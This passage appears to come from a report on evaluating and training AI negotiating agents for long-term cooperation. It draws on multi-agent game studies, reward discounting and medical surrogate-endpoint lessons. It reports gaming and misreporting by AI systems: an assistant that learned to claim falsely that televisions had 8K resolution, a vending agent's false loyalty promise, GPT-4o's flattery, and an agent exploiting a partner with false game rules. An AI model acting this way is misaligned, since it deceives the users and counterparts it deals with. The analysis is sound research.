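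A brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of the reasoning models more reciprocal, which suggests they could reason about a long relationship but didn't do so by default. Two evaluators could therefore rank the same models differently if only one mentioned the long run. A reminder isn't always enough, though. The agents in *The Memory Curse* had the same kind of instruction before every move, and many still stopped cooperating.

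### The same partner or a new one each round

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate in the same four kinds of game. Their six models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are stronger than the models in *The Memory Curse*. They told each agent to maximise its own points and matched every model with every other.

In one condition, agents played a single game. In another they kept the same partner, saw the last three rounds, and had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. In a third, they met a random new partner each round and could see what that partner had done in its recent games. The table gives each model's average payoff on a scale where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what everyone gets if all cooperate:

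| Model | Single game | Same partner | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

Keeping the same partner worked much better than reputation. The order of the models nearly reverses between the last two columns, with a rank correlation of −.71. The two versions of Gemini do best with a fixed partner and worst with changing ones. The evidence is weak because there are only six models and each figure has a margin of roughly 0.12 to 0.18 either way. But if the reversal is real, an agent that does well in a lasting relationship may do badly in a market where it meets strangers who know its record.

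In single games, all the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time, so these games didn't show what most of the models could do with a fixed partner. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, so an evaluator who counted cooperative moves would have rated it the most cooperative. But it had the lowest payoff with a fixed partner, and it often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma even though it expected to meet the same partner again.

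Agents in the reputation condition cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last game than with one that had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. This resembles image scoring, in which an agent that refuses to help a cheat damages its own reputation. In a second version, Tewolde and colleagues also showed agents what a partner's earlier partners had done, so that they could tell a justified defection from an unprovoked one. The average payoff fell from 0.32 to 0.23, although Sugden's theory of standing suggests that this information should help. The models may have had trouble using it, or it may have given them more reasons to distrust each other.

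Competition between models had opposite effects in single and repeated games. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned most, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in single games but rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated games with a fixed partner. Firms that choose agents by their results would therefore strengthen cooperation if they measured results over repeated deals, but drive it out if they measured them in single deals.

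With fixed partners, changing the history length between two and four rounds made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. This doesn't contradict *The Memory Curse*, where the largest drop for GPT-OSS-20B came between histories of three and five rounds. The games were also short, which leaves little late behaviour to compare with early behaviour. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, games last five rounds on average and only 13% reach the tenth.

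### Trust scores that carry over

An agent that deals with the same parties for months may keep a short summary of each one instead of a full record. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested a single number as the summary. Five agents negotiated over a series of 20 projects. Each project had five issues with four options each, and a deal needed four votes out of five. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail.

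The agents remembered nothing from earlier negotiations except a private trust score for each of the others, between 0 and 1. All scores started at 0.5. After each negotiation, an agent read the transcript, rated the others' conduct and updated its scores. With two of the three methods that Sarker and colleagues tried, the new score was 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest rating. A party that earned a rating of 0.2 every time would fall from 0.5 to 0.41 after one negotiation and 0.25 after five. One that earned 0.7 would rise to 0.56 and then 0.67. (The third method counted good and bad acts, and a formula turned the counts into a score.)

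In both models that Sarker and colleagues studied closely, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemini-2.5-Flash, honest agents identified the saboteur as the least trustworthy party fairly quickly. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, they scored the saboteur below every other party in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, compared with 25% expected from random scores.

Knowing this did little good by itself. The largest improvement came from Grok-4.1-Fast in a second setting, where only one of the four honest parties was a hard bargainer:

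| What the honest agents had | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores without instructions on using them | 35.5% to 45.0% |
| Instructions, with every score fixed at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Instructions, with random scores | 55.5% |
| Instructions, with real scores | 58.0% to 68.5% |

The ranges cover the three scoring methods. The best result is 23 points higher than the result without trust scores. Some of that gain may not come from knowing who the saboteur is, because agents with random scores reached deals 10 points more often than agents with no scores. That difference could be due to chance, however.

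Agents without instructions formed useful scores but didn't act on them. Sarker and colleagues found this when they tested whether instructions helped by making the scores more accurate. They gave scores formed without instructions to agents that had instructions, and these agents reached a deal in 61.5% to 66.0% of negotiations, about as often as agents that had instructions from the start.

Acting on knowledge of who the saboteur is matters because a deal could survive only one rejection. The saboteur usually cast that rejection, so all four honest parties had to agree. Hard bargainers often rejected a deal they could have accepted, hoping for better terms, and the deal failed because the saboteur had rejected it too. In the main setting, about 90% of the failed Gemini negotiations with trust scores included such a case. The party holding out had usually identified the saboteur, but in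 only 0.8% of cases did it recognise that this made its own vote decisive.

The instructions did not clearly help Gemini in either setting. It sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it trusted the proposer, then rejected the deal anyway. Sarker and colleagues chose these two models partly because the others had little room to improve or often accepted deals worse than no deal, so the result may not apply to other models.

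### Ratings of a relationship and what follows

Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament ended too early to show whether an AI counterpart's satisfaction predicts what it does next. *SOTOPIA*, a test in which language models role-play social encounters, has a similar limitation because a judge rates the relationship at the end of an episode. Two agents that part on warm terms get a good rating whether or not either would keep a promise the following week. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* extends the test to a series of episodes, over which the agents' performance declines. That decline is a reason to doubt a score taken after the first episode, but average performance could fall without changing how the agents rank.

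Sarker and colleagues' trust scores come closer to a rating checked against later conduct. Each agent set its scores after one negotiation and voted in the next. When a proposal was good enough to accept, agents accepted it 9 to 40 percentage points more often from a party they trusted than from one they distrusted, depending on the model and method. But the agents could see their own scores when they voted, and some had instructions to use them. To find out whether the scores predict conduct without influencing it, an evaluator could hide them from the agents, let the agents keep their transcripts, and compare the scores with the votes.

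Low trust didn't always mean a party had behaved badly. In one method, agents scored one another with fixed formulas based on votes and proposals, such as how often a party rejected deals that most others accepted. When Gemini used this method, only 27% to 30% of its votes on proposals from distrusted parties were on the saboteur's proposals. Most were on proposals from honest hard bargainers, who wanted a deal but on better terms. A purchasing agent that haggles openly and keeps its word could lose its reputation in the same way.

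## Training AI agents on immediate or on later outcomes

Scoring an agent doesn't change its behavior, so one with a low trust score goes on haggling as before unless a developer trains it on the score. An evaluator who uses a poor criterion only ranks the agents wrongly, but training on that criterion makes them steadily better at whatever it records, including parts unrelated to the real goal.

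The usual method is reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a number, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. When rewards arrive over many steps, the algorithm adds them up using a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A repeated game with continuation probability γ gives the same sum, but here the developer chooses the number. That choice can decide which conduct the training favours. For the hard bargainer and the milder agent in the packaging example, a year of savings adds up as follows:

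| Monthly discount factor | Hard bargainer | Milder agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first month only) | $1,800 | $600 |
| .8 | $3,284 | $2,794 |
| .9 | $2,645 | $4,305 |
| 1 (no discounting) | $900 | $7,200 |

Below about .83, training on the whole year's savings would still push an agent towards the conduct that loses the supplier.

### Negotiators rewarded for one deal

Several studies from 2026 train language models to negotiate, and most reward them for a single deal. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a seller bargains over a contract of 7 to 10 issues with a buyer whose weights never change. Each conversation lasts at most twelve rounds and counts as one complete training example, so the buyer's behavior in the next contract negotiation can't affect the reward.

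These methods work by their own measure. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model trained on economic reward captured more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. The agents in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) learned to concede more selectively. In one haggling task, they opened lower and conceded more slowly. In another task, though, reinforcement learning cut the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 4.5% to 0.5%.

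When a distinction doesn't affect an agent's reward, the agent tends not to act on it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes agents that learned from examples to be selective about deals, then lost some of that selectivity in reinforcement learning. The reward was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a deal worse than none, so the agents had no reason to prefer walking away. The paper suggests an explicit penalty for bad deals. A reward based on a single deal likewise doesn't distinguish between a supplier who will come back and one who won't.

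### Ratings before and after the consequences

The clearest measurements of the effects of immediate rewards come from assistants that advise people. Developers often train these assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases the reward on people's judgements of the model's answers. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the timing of those judgements matters.

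The main setting was a shop. A customer, played by a language model, needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop offered three products, and only the AI assistant could see their features. The customer asked questions and then bought a product or left. In the ordinary version, the customer compared two such conversations straight away and picked the better one. In the hindsight version, a model first simulated what happened next, so the customer learned whether the product met the requirement before comparing the conversations. The researchers then trained one assistant on each set of choices.

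Actual benefit was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when a $1,000 television was suitable scored .67. One assistant trained on immediate feedback averaged .97 for satisfaction, on a scale from −1 to 1, but −.71 for actual benefit. It had learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When it was trained on hindsight feedback instead, satisfaction was lower, at .41, but actual benefit was higher, at .18.

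Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use two of the trained assistants:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −.16 | .43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Someone who compared the assistants by their ratings at the end of the conversation would have called it a tie.

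Training on the immediate rating also seems to have made it a worse predictor of actual benefit. The two correlated significantly for the hindsight assistant but not for the assistant trained on the immediate rating. With about 100 people per assistant, the reported significance levels imply a correlation of roughly .34 for the first and between -.07 and .07 for the second. The difference is only borderline significant, but it is what one would expect if an assistant learns to produce high ratings whether or not its advice is good. A rating that is a good predictor of benefit before training may therefore need to be checked again afterwards.

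### From a customer to a counterpart

*RLHS* concerns an assistant and the person it is meant to help, but part of the mechanism also applies to two agents that bargain. A rating at the end of a conversation depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the conversation can change those expectations. If a developer rewarded a purchasing agent for its supplier's satisfaction at signing, the agent could earn the reward by promising large future orders. One vending agent made a similar promise when it falsely assured a supplier of exclusive loyalty.

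Training on simulated outcomes carries over less well to agents that deal with each other repeatedly. What an assistant says about a television doesn't change whether it has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues' argument for simulated outcomes relies on this, because the simulator can ignore the conversation when it works out how good the product is, and the assistant then gains nothing by misrepresenting the product. But a supplier's later conduct depends on what the agent said to it. A simulator that left out the agent's threats couldn't predict the supplier's retaliation, and one that included them could be influenced by the agent's words.

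The shopping assistant is also meant to serve the customer who rates it, whereas a purchasing agent serves the manufacturer. The supplier's satisfaction matters to the manufacturer mainly because it affects what the supplier does next.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI found a similar problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, and on April 28 it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

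OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward that had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI didn't say how much the ratings contributed to the shift.

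The tests before release looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but OpenAI measured their response partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback it had used to train the model, which made the trial a weak check on the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response.

OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction in future, but it's not clear that its tests failed because they measured too short a period. The flattery was clear two days after the release was complete, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests checked for it. A better measure, taken just as early, might have caught it.

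### Greed under a longer reward

Rewarding bargaining agents for a whole series of dealings, as the hindsight results suggest, isn't enough by itself to keep them from becoming greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on games of ten rounds with a discount factor of .9 or .96, so later rounds counted for a good deal. The models still became greedy when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

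One of the three games was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and neutral labels, so that the models wouldn't recognise it. In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each agent values each kind of item at 1 or 10 points apiece, and both can see all the values. They write down how many of each they want, and if the claims exceed the supply, they share the items in proportion to their claims.

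The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each agent gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two divide ten coins. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message before claiming coins, and both see the hands and claims afterwards, so each can tell whether the other lied. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, which are worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If they always leave all the coins to the winner, they average 50 points each.

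In ordinary training, each agent played against a copy of itself and learned only from its own reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families ended up near the greedy payoff in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

This can happen because a longer future gives an agent no reason to cooperate with a partner that doesn't reciprocate, and a copy of a model that hasn't learned to reciprocate won't reciprocate either. The algorithm also treats the partner as a fixed part of the environment, although the partner is learning too.

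### Taking the partner's learning into account

Piche and colleagues' remedy is a method called Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small neural networks. An agent's "advantage" in a round is how much better its total from then on turned out than in comparable games. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term to the credit for a move in round t:

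credit = own(t) + β · γ · partner(t) · [γ · own(t−1) + γ² · own(t−2) + …]

Here "own" and "partner" are the two agents' advantages, and β sets the strength of the new term. The rationale is that a partner learns to repeat moves that led to good results for itself. The agent therefore gains by letting the partner do well after moves that helped the agent, because the partner will then make such moves more often. Letting it do well after moves that hurt the agent would reinforce those moves too.

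Suppose β is 1, γ is .9 and there has been one earlier round. Defecting now would give the agent an advantage of 1 and its partner an advantage of −2. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round was also 1, the credit is 1 − 1.62 = −.62, and training makes defection less likely. If the earlier advantage was −1, the credit is 1 + 1.62 = 2.62, and training makes defection more likely. The agent learns to treat its partner well when earlier rounds have gone well for the agent, and to punish its partner when they haven't.

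In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round with their own copies, where 3 is full cooperation. Without the new term they averaged 1.0. The results for Trust-and-Split show how they fare with other partners, including greedy ones:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
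| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The cooperators were trained on the two agents' combined reward. They do best with one another, but lose almost two thirds of their points with a greedy partner. The greedy agent scores 50.6 against them, barely more than the 49.9 they score with one another, so nearly all the points they lose benefit neither agent. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment loses far less to a greedy partner. It also takes some advantage of unconditional cooperators, which a manufacturer might not mind but a supplier would.

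The eight training runs averaged 41.6, but two of them ended in greed, at about 27.5, so the other six averaged about 46.

Piche and colleagues also trained a new agent, by the ordinary method, against a fixed opponent. The new agent learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent, but it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, after about 50 training steps. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. Studies that train a negotiator against one fixed partner also risk teaching it to exploit that partner's weaknesses.

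Training an agent with Advantage Alignment requires knowing the partner's rewards, which a developer has in a simulation but not with a real supplier. The finished agent doesn't need them. The method has worked only with Qwen 2.5 models so far. In three runs with another model, Olmo 3, the output became malformed.

Training agents with varied partners may have a similar effect without that information. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, not full language models, on a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Agents learned to cooperate through standard reinforcement learning when they played half their games against other learners and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. They ended up defecting against each other if they played only against another learner or were told at the start whom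 they were facing.

Weis and colleagues' explanation is based on extortion. An agent that meets many kinds of partner has to work out during the game which kind it is facing and adapt. Another agent can exploit this by rewarding it for cooperating on unequal terms. When two such agents try this on each other, each pushes the other towards more cooperation. Presumably this only works if the partners really differ from one another. Piche and colleagues also had agents play older copies of themselves, without the Advantage Alignment term, and every run turned greedy.

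### Negotiators that meet again

None of these experiments directly tests whether training on single deals harms later relations. A direct test would train one set of negotiators on single deals and another on repeated dealings, then compare how long each set's partners stay and how often they retaliate. Trust-and-Split comes closest because its agents talk, divide something and meet again, but all of them trained on ten-round games.

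Other work from 2026 covers only parts of the question. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) deals with repeated negotiation, but its agents adapt by simulating the opponent as they negotiate, rather than by training on later outcomes. Sarker and colleagues' negotiators carried trust scores from one project to the next, also without any change to their weights. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) does train agents to use reputation, but in a game without bargaining, where ten agents decide whether to help one another. Cooperation fell if the agents lost either their own experience of a partner or the gossip about it.

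The harm is therefore an inference from three facts. Rewards for a single deal don't reflect what partners do later, an assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead its users, and agents that learned only from their own payoffs became greedy. The inference is reasonable, but there is some evidence against it.

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on SOTOPIA's role-played encounters, with GPT-4o as the judge. Rewarding only the agent's private goal, with separate credit for each remark, raised the goal score from 6.76 to 7.21 and left the score for the quality of the relationship unchanged at 2.49. Rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score just as much, to 7.24, and the relationship score to 3.61. The two therefore don't have to conflict, but the relationship score still comes from the end of a single conversation.

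### The cost of waiting

The most basic problem with training on later rewards is noise. If every deal adds an independent random disturbance of the same size, the variance of a long total discounted by γ per deal is 1/(1 − γ²) times that of a single deal, or about 5 times when γ is .9 and 13 times when it is .96. Detecting the effect of one remark then takes about 5 or 13 times as many examples, unless the remark also has larger effects later on.

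Developers can remove some of the noise by comparing each game only with others that had the same random events, such as the same hands in the same rounds. When Piche and colleagues did this, their agents averaged 41.3 in Trust-and-Split, up from 27.0 without it, which is no better than greedy play.

Real outcomes also take time to appear. A twelve-month contract gives one renewal decision a year, and the model may have changed by then. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. *RLHS* gives a bound on how much can be missed by measuring outcomes sooner. Stopping after twelve further steps can miss up to 25% of the largest possible difference between two ways of behaving when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and up to 59% when it is 0.96.

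Even when the outcome is known, someone has to decide which action caused it. A supplier might leave in month four because of a threat in month one, a late payment in month three, or neither. Yu and colleagues tried several ways of dividing a conversation's final goal score among the remarks in it:

| Credit for each remark | Goal score | Relationship score |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of examples only) | 6.76 | 2.49 |
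| The whole final score for every remark | 5.61 | 1.84 |
| A share of the final score | 6.74 | 1.82 |
| A separate judgement of each remark | 7.21 | 2.49 |

Giving every remark the whole final score made the agent worse than no reinforcement learning at all. The agent did much better when the judge labelled remarks after reading the whole conversation. With a reward that combined the goal, the relationship and the search for information, its goal score was then 7.81, compared with 6.69 when the judge labelled remarks as the conversation went along. These conversations lasted a few minutes, and nobody knows how well a model could trace the loss of a supplier back through a year of messages. Another approach, which Liu and colleagues used, is to train on examples of forward-looking reasoning instead of a reward, though their model may only have learned to cooperate with everybody.

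Simulating later outcomes avoids waiting for them, but the simulation may get them wrong. In *RLHS*, a much smaller simulator still gave a positive benefit (.12, compared with .18 for the large one), but it only had to determine whether a product met a requirement. Predicting how a supplier will react to a threat is harder, and an agent that trains against a simulated supplier for long enough will tend to find threats that the simulated supplier ignores but a real one would react to.

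Different judge models can make the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues' improvements held up across five judge models and five partner models, but people who rated the conversations saw a much smaller gain. GPT-4o gave goal scores of 7.21 for training on the goal alone and 7.81 for the combined reward, while the human raters gave 5.80 and 5.89.

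## Predicting long-run outcomes from early ones

Each supplier's renewal decision takes a year to arrive, so evaluators will want to judge an agent by an early result, such as the price it got, and treat that as a forecast. If a test predicts deal outcomes, and deal outcomes predict whether partners stay, both correlations must be very high before evaluators can conclude that the test predicts whether partners stay.

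Suppose a test correlates .50 with deal outcomes, and deal outcomes correlate .30 with continuation. If a and b are the two known correlations, the third must lie between

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] and ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With these figures, the test's correlation with continuation can be anywhere from −.68 to .98. The correlation is .15 if the test is related to continuation only through deal outcomes. But if, among agents with equal deal outcomes, those with higher test scores keep fewer partners (a correlation of −.30), the overall correlation is −.10, and choosing agents with high scores slightly shortens relationships.

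If a test has a positive correlation a with deal outcomes, and deal outcomes have a positive correlation b with continuation, the test is guaranteed to correlate positively with continuation only if a² + b² is greater than 1. When a is .50, b must be more than .87, which is far higher than most measures of conduct reach. The evaluator therefore has to follow at least one group of agents for long enough to calculate the correlation between the test and continuation directly. It is harder to decide when the early result alone is enough for the next group.

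### A misleading surrogate in medicine

Doctors have long used early measurements in place of late outcomes, sometimes with terrible results. Ventricular arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat that starts in the lower chambers of the heart, is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. Three drugs suppressed it, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for severe cases without any trial showing that they saved lives. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, according to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996).

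The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested antiarrhythmic drugs on people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's arrhythmia, and found one for 75% of those recruited. They then randomly assigned these 1,727 patients to a drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already responded well by the early measure. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

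Arrhythmia really did predict death. But a doctor needs to know whether suppressing it with a particular drug prevents death, which is a different question. As Fleming and DeMets put it, "A correlate does not a surrogate make." They describe four ways an early measure can fail, and each has a counterpart in purchasing:

| Why the early measure misleads | Example with a supplier |
|---|---|
| It goes with the late outcome but doesn't cause it | Well-run suppliers answer quickly and tend to renew, but pressing a supplier for quick answers won't make it renew |
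| The late outcome has other causes, which the change leaves alone | The agent writes friendlier messages, but the supplier leaves over late payments |
| The change works in a way the early measure misses | The agent pays early, which wins renewals without affecting the price |
| The change has side effects | A threat wins a discount and sends the supplier looking for other customers |

Fleming and DeMets consider side effects the most important of these. In 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. But in a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. The same early measure can therefore mislead about one treatment and not another. Similarly, discounts that an agent gets by ordering further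 ahead may be associated with long relationships, even if discounts it gets by threats are not.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have since applied the heart trial's result to kinds of heart disease that the trial did not cover.

### Prentice's conditions

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed calling an early measure a "surrogate" only if testing for a treatment's effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. This definition essentially requires the surrogate to "capture" any relationship between the treatment and the true outcome.

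*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists the four conditions that researchers check in practice. The treatment must affect the late outcome, it must affect the early one, and the two outcomes must be correlated. Finally, the treatment's effect on the late outcome must become statistically insignificant after researchers adjust for the early one.

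For a purchasing agent, the treatment could be a new version of its instructions, the early outcome a supplier's rating of the deal, and the late outcome renewal. Here are invented results for 100 suppliers in each group:

| | Old version | New version, if ratings capture everything | New version, if it earns ratings with empty promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers that rate the deal good | 50 | 70 | 70 |
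| Of these, renew | 40 | 56 | 35 |
| Other suppliers | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, renew | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Total renewals | 60 | 68 | 47 |

In the middle column, a supplier that rates the deal good has an 80% chance of renewing with either version, so the better ratings correctly predict eight more renewals. In the last column, the ratings are just as good, but that chance is 50% with the new version, so 13 fewer suppliers renew than with the old one.

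*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning medical trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. A small study can easily find no statistically significant effect after adjustment even when most of the effect remains. The check also requires late outcomes for the new version, and a surrogate is meant to avoid the wait for those. Without them, an evaluator can only confirm that ratings worked as a surrogate for earlier versions and argue that the new version earns its ratings in the same way.

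### The surrogate paradox

Even when a treatment has no side effects, so that it affects the late outcome only through the early one, the forecast can have the wrong sign. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the early outcome on average, improving the early outcome improves the late one on average, and yet the treatment makes the late outcome worse. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, give an example with an invented heart drug and two kinds of patient whom the researchers can't tell apart:

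| | Kind A (30% of patients) | Kind B (70% of patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia suppressed without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Arrhythmia suppressed with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survive if not suppressed | 0% | 98% |
| Survive if suppressed | 98% | 99% |

The drug causes a net 49 deaths per 1,000 patients, although multiplying its average effect on arrhythmia by the average effect of suppression on survival suggests that it saves about 187. The drug raises the share of patients with suppressed arrhythmia by 62 percentage points, and suppressing everyone's arrhythmia would raise survival by 30 points compared with suppressing no one's. Among the 700 patients of kind B, the drug suppresses arrhythmia in 679 more people, which saves about seven of them because suppression hardly affects their survival. Among the 300 of kind A, it suppresses arrhythmia in 57 fewer people, and about 56 of those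 die as a result.

A new purchasing agent could produce the same pattern by pleasing suppliers that would have stayed anyway, perhaps because they depend on its orders, while annoying suppliers that have other customers. Its average rating would rise even though fewer suppliers renewed. If the evaluator recorded each supplier's alternatives before the first deal, it could calculate the effect separately for suppliers with good alternatives and those without.

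*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, people with better early outcomes must do at least as well later as people with worse ones. Second, the treatment must not lower any part of the distribution of early outcomes. Third, among people with the same early outcome, those who had the treatment must do no worse later than those who did not. The invented drug fails the third condition, because among patients whose arrhythmia is not suppressed, 97% survive without the drug and about 10% survive with it.

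Checking that condition also requires late outcomes under the new treatment. Yin and colleagues derived a test that instead uses early and late outcomes under the old treatment, early outcomes under the new one, and an estimate from earlier research of how much the early outcome affects the late one. To rule out the paradox, that effect has to exceed a threshold. For the invented drug, the threshold is 37.2 percentage points: the 7% of patients who remain unsuppressed with the drug, plus the 30.2% who are both suppressed and alive without it. The actual effect is 30.1 points, so the test correctly indicates that the paradox is possible. This version of the test assumes that the treatment has no side effects, so it wouldn't be safe to use for an agent that threatens its suppliers.

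### Better deals or better agents

An evaluator may find that deals with high supplier ratings usually lead to renewals. This doesn't show that agents with higher average ratings get more renewals, so the evaluator may still be unable to use ratings to choose between agents.

In breast cancer, a doctor could use one early result of drug treatment to forecast a patient's future, but not to decide which drug was better. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes 12 trials with 11,955 patients who had drug treatment before surgery. Patients with no tumour left at the time of surgery had less than half the others' risk of relapse or death at any given time (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on the share of tumour-free patients explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on later outcomes.

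One reason early results can predict long-run outcomes poorly is that doctors react to them. They may give stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours remain, which reduces the difference the first drug would have made. A firm that sends a manager to apologise after every badly rated deal would weaken the link between ratings and renewals in the same way. The evaluator should log such interventions or withhold the early results from the firm until the study ends.

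The link between treatments' effects on an early outcome and their effects on a later one can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, drugs' effects on how long patients lived without the disease getting worse once explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. In a later analysis, covering a period when more follow-up treatments were available, they explained 46%.

### How often do early and late results disagree?

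Online platforms have the most experience forecasting late effects from short experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that effects rarely switch between positive and negative over time. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, researchers would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months.

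The exceptions included aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave, and changes to the quality of what users see. For example, Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar material for a randomly chosen group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than other users after two years.

Pressing a supplier for too low a price resembles charging players too much, so bargaining agents may be among the exceptions. The general finding is also uncertain, because platforms usually end experiments early if the results look very good or very bad, so the long ones aren't typical. The experts agreed that systematic evidence was scarce. Two months is also short for a business relationship, and unlike a supplier, a single user among millions can't respond to bad treatment by raising the price.

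The experts also found it hard to improve on a very simple forecast, which uses the effect on an early version of an outcome as the estimate of the later effect. An evaluator predicting renewals after a year might therefore do better with the share of partners who place a second order than with the price of the first deal.

### Combining several early measures

When a simple forecast is not good enough, researchers can combine several early measures into a surrogate index, weighting each by how well it predicts the late outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2016) uses two data sets. The first comes from an experiment and records the treatment and the early measures. The second records the early measures and the late outcome, but not who was treated. The researchers fit a model to the second set, use it to predict the late outcome for everyone in the experiment, and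 compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

With a linear model, this means multiplying each early effect by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose past records provide the weights below, and an experiment compares a new version of the purchasing agent with the old one:

| First-month measure | Effect of the new version | Change in chance of renewal per unit | Contribution |
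|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, in percentage points | +5 | −1 point | −5 points |
| Disputes per supplier | +0.5 | −8 points | −4 points |
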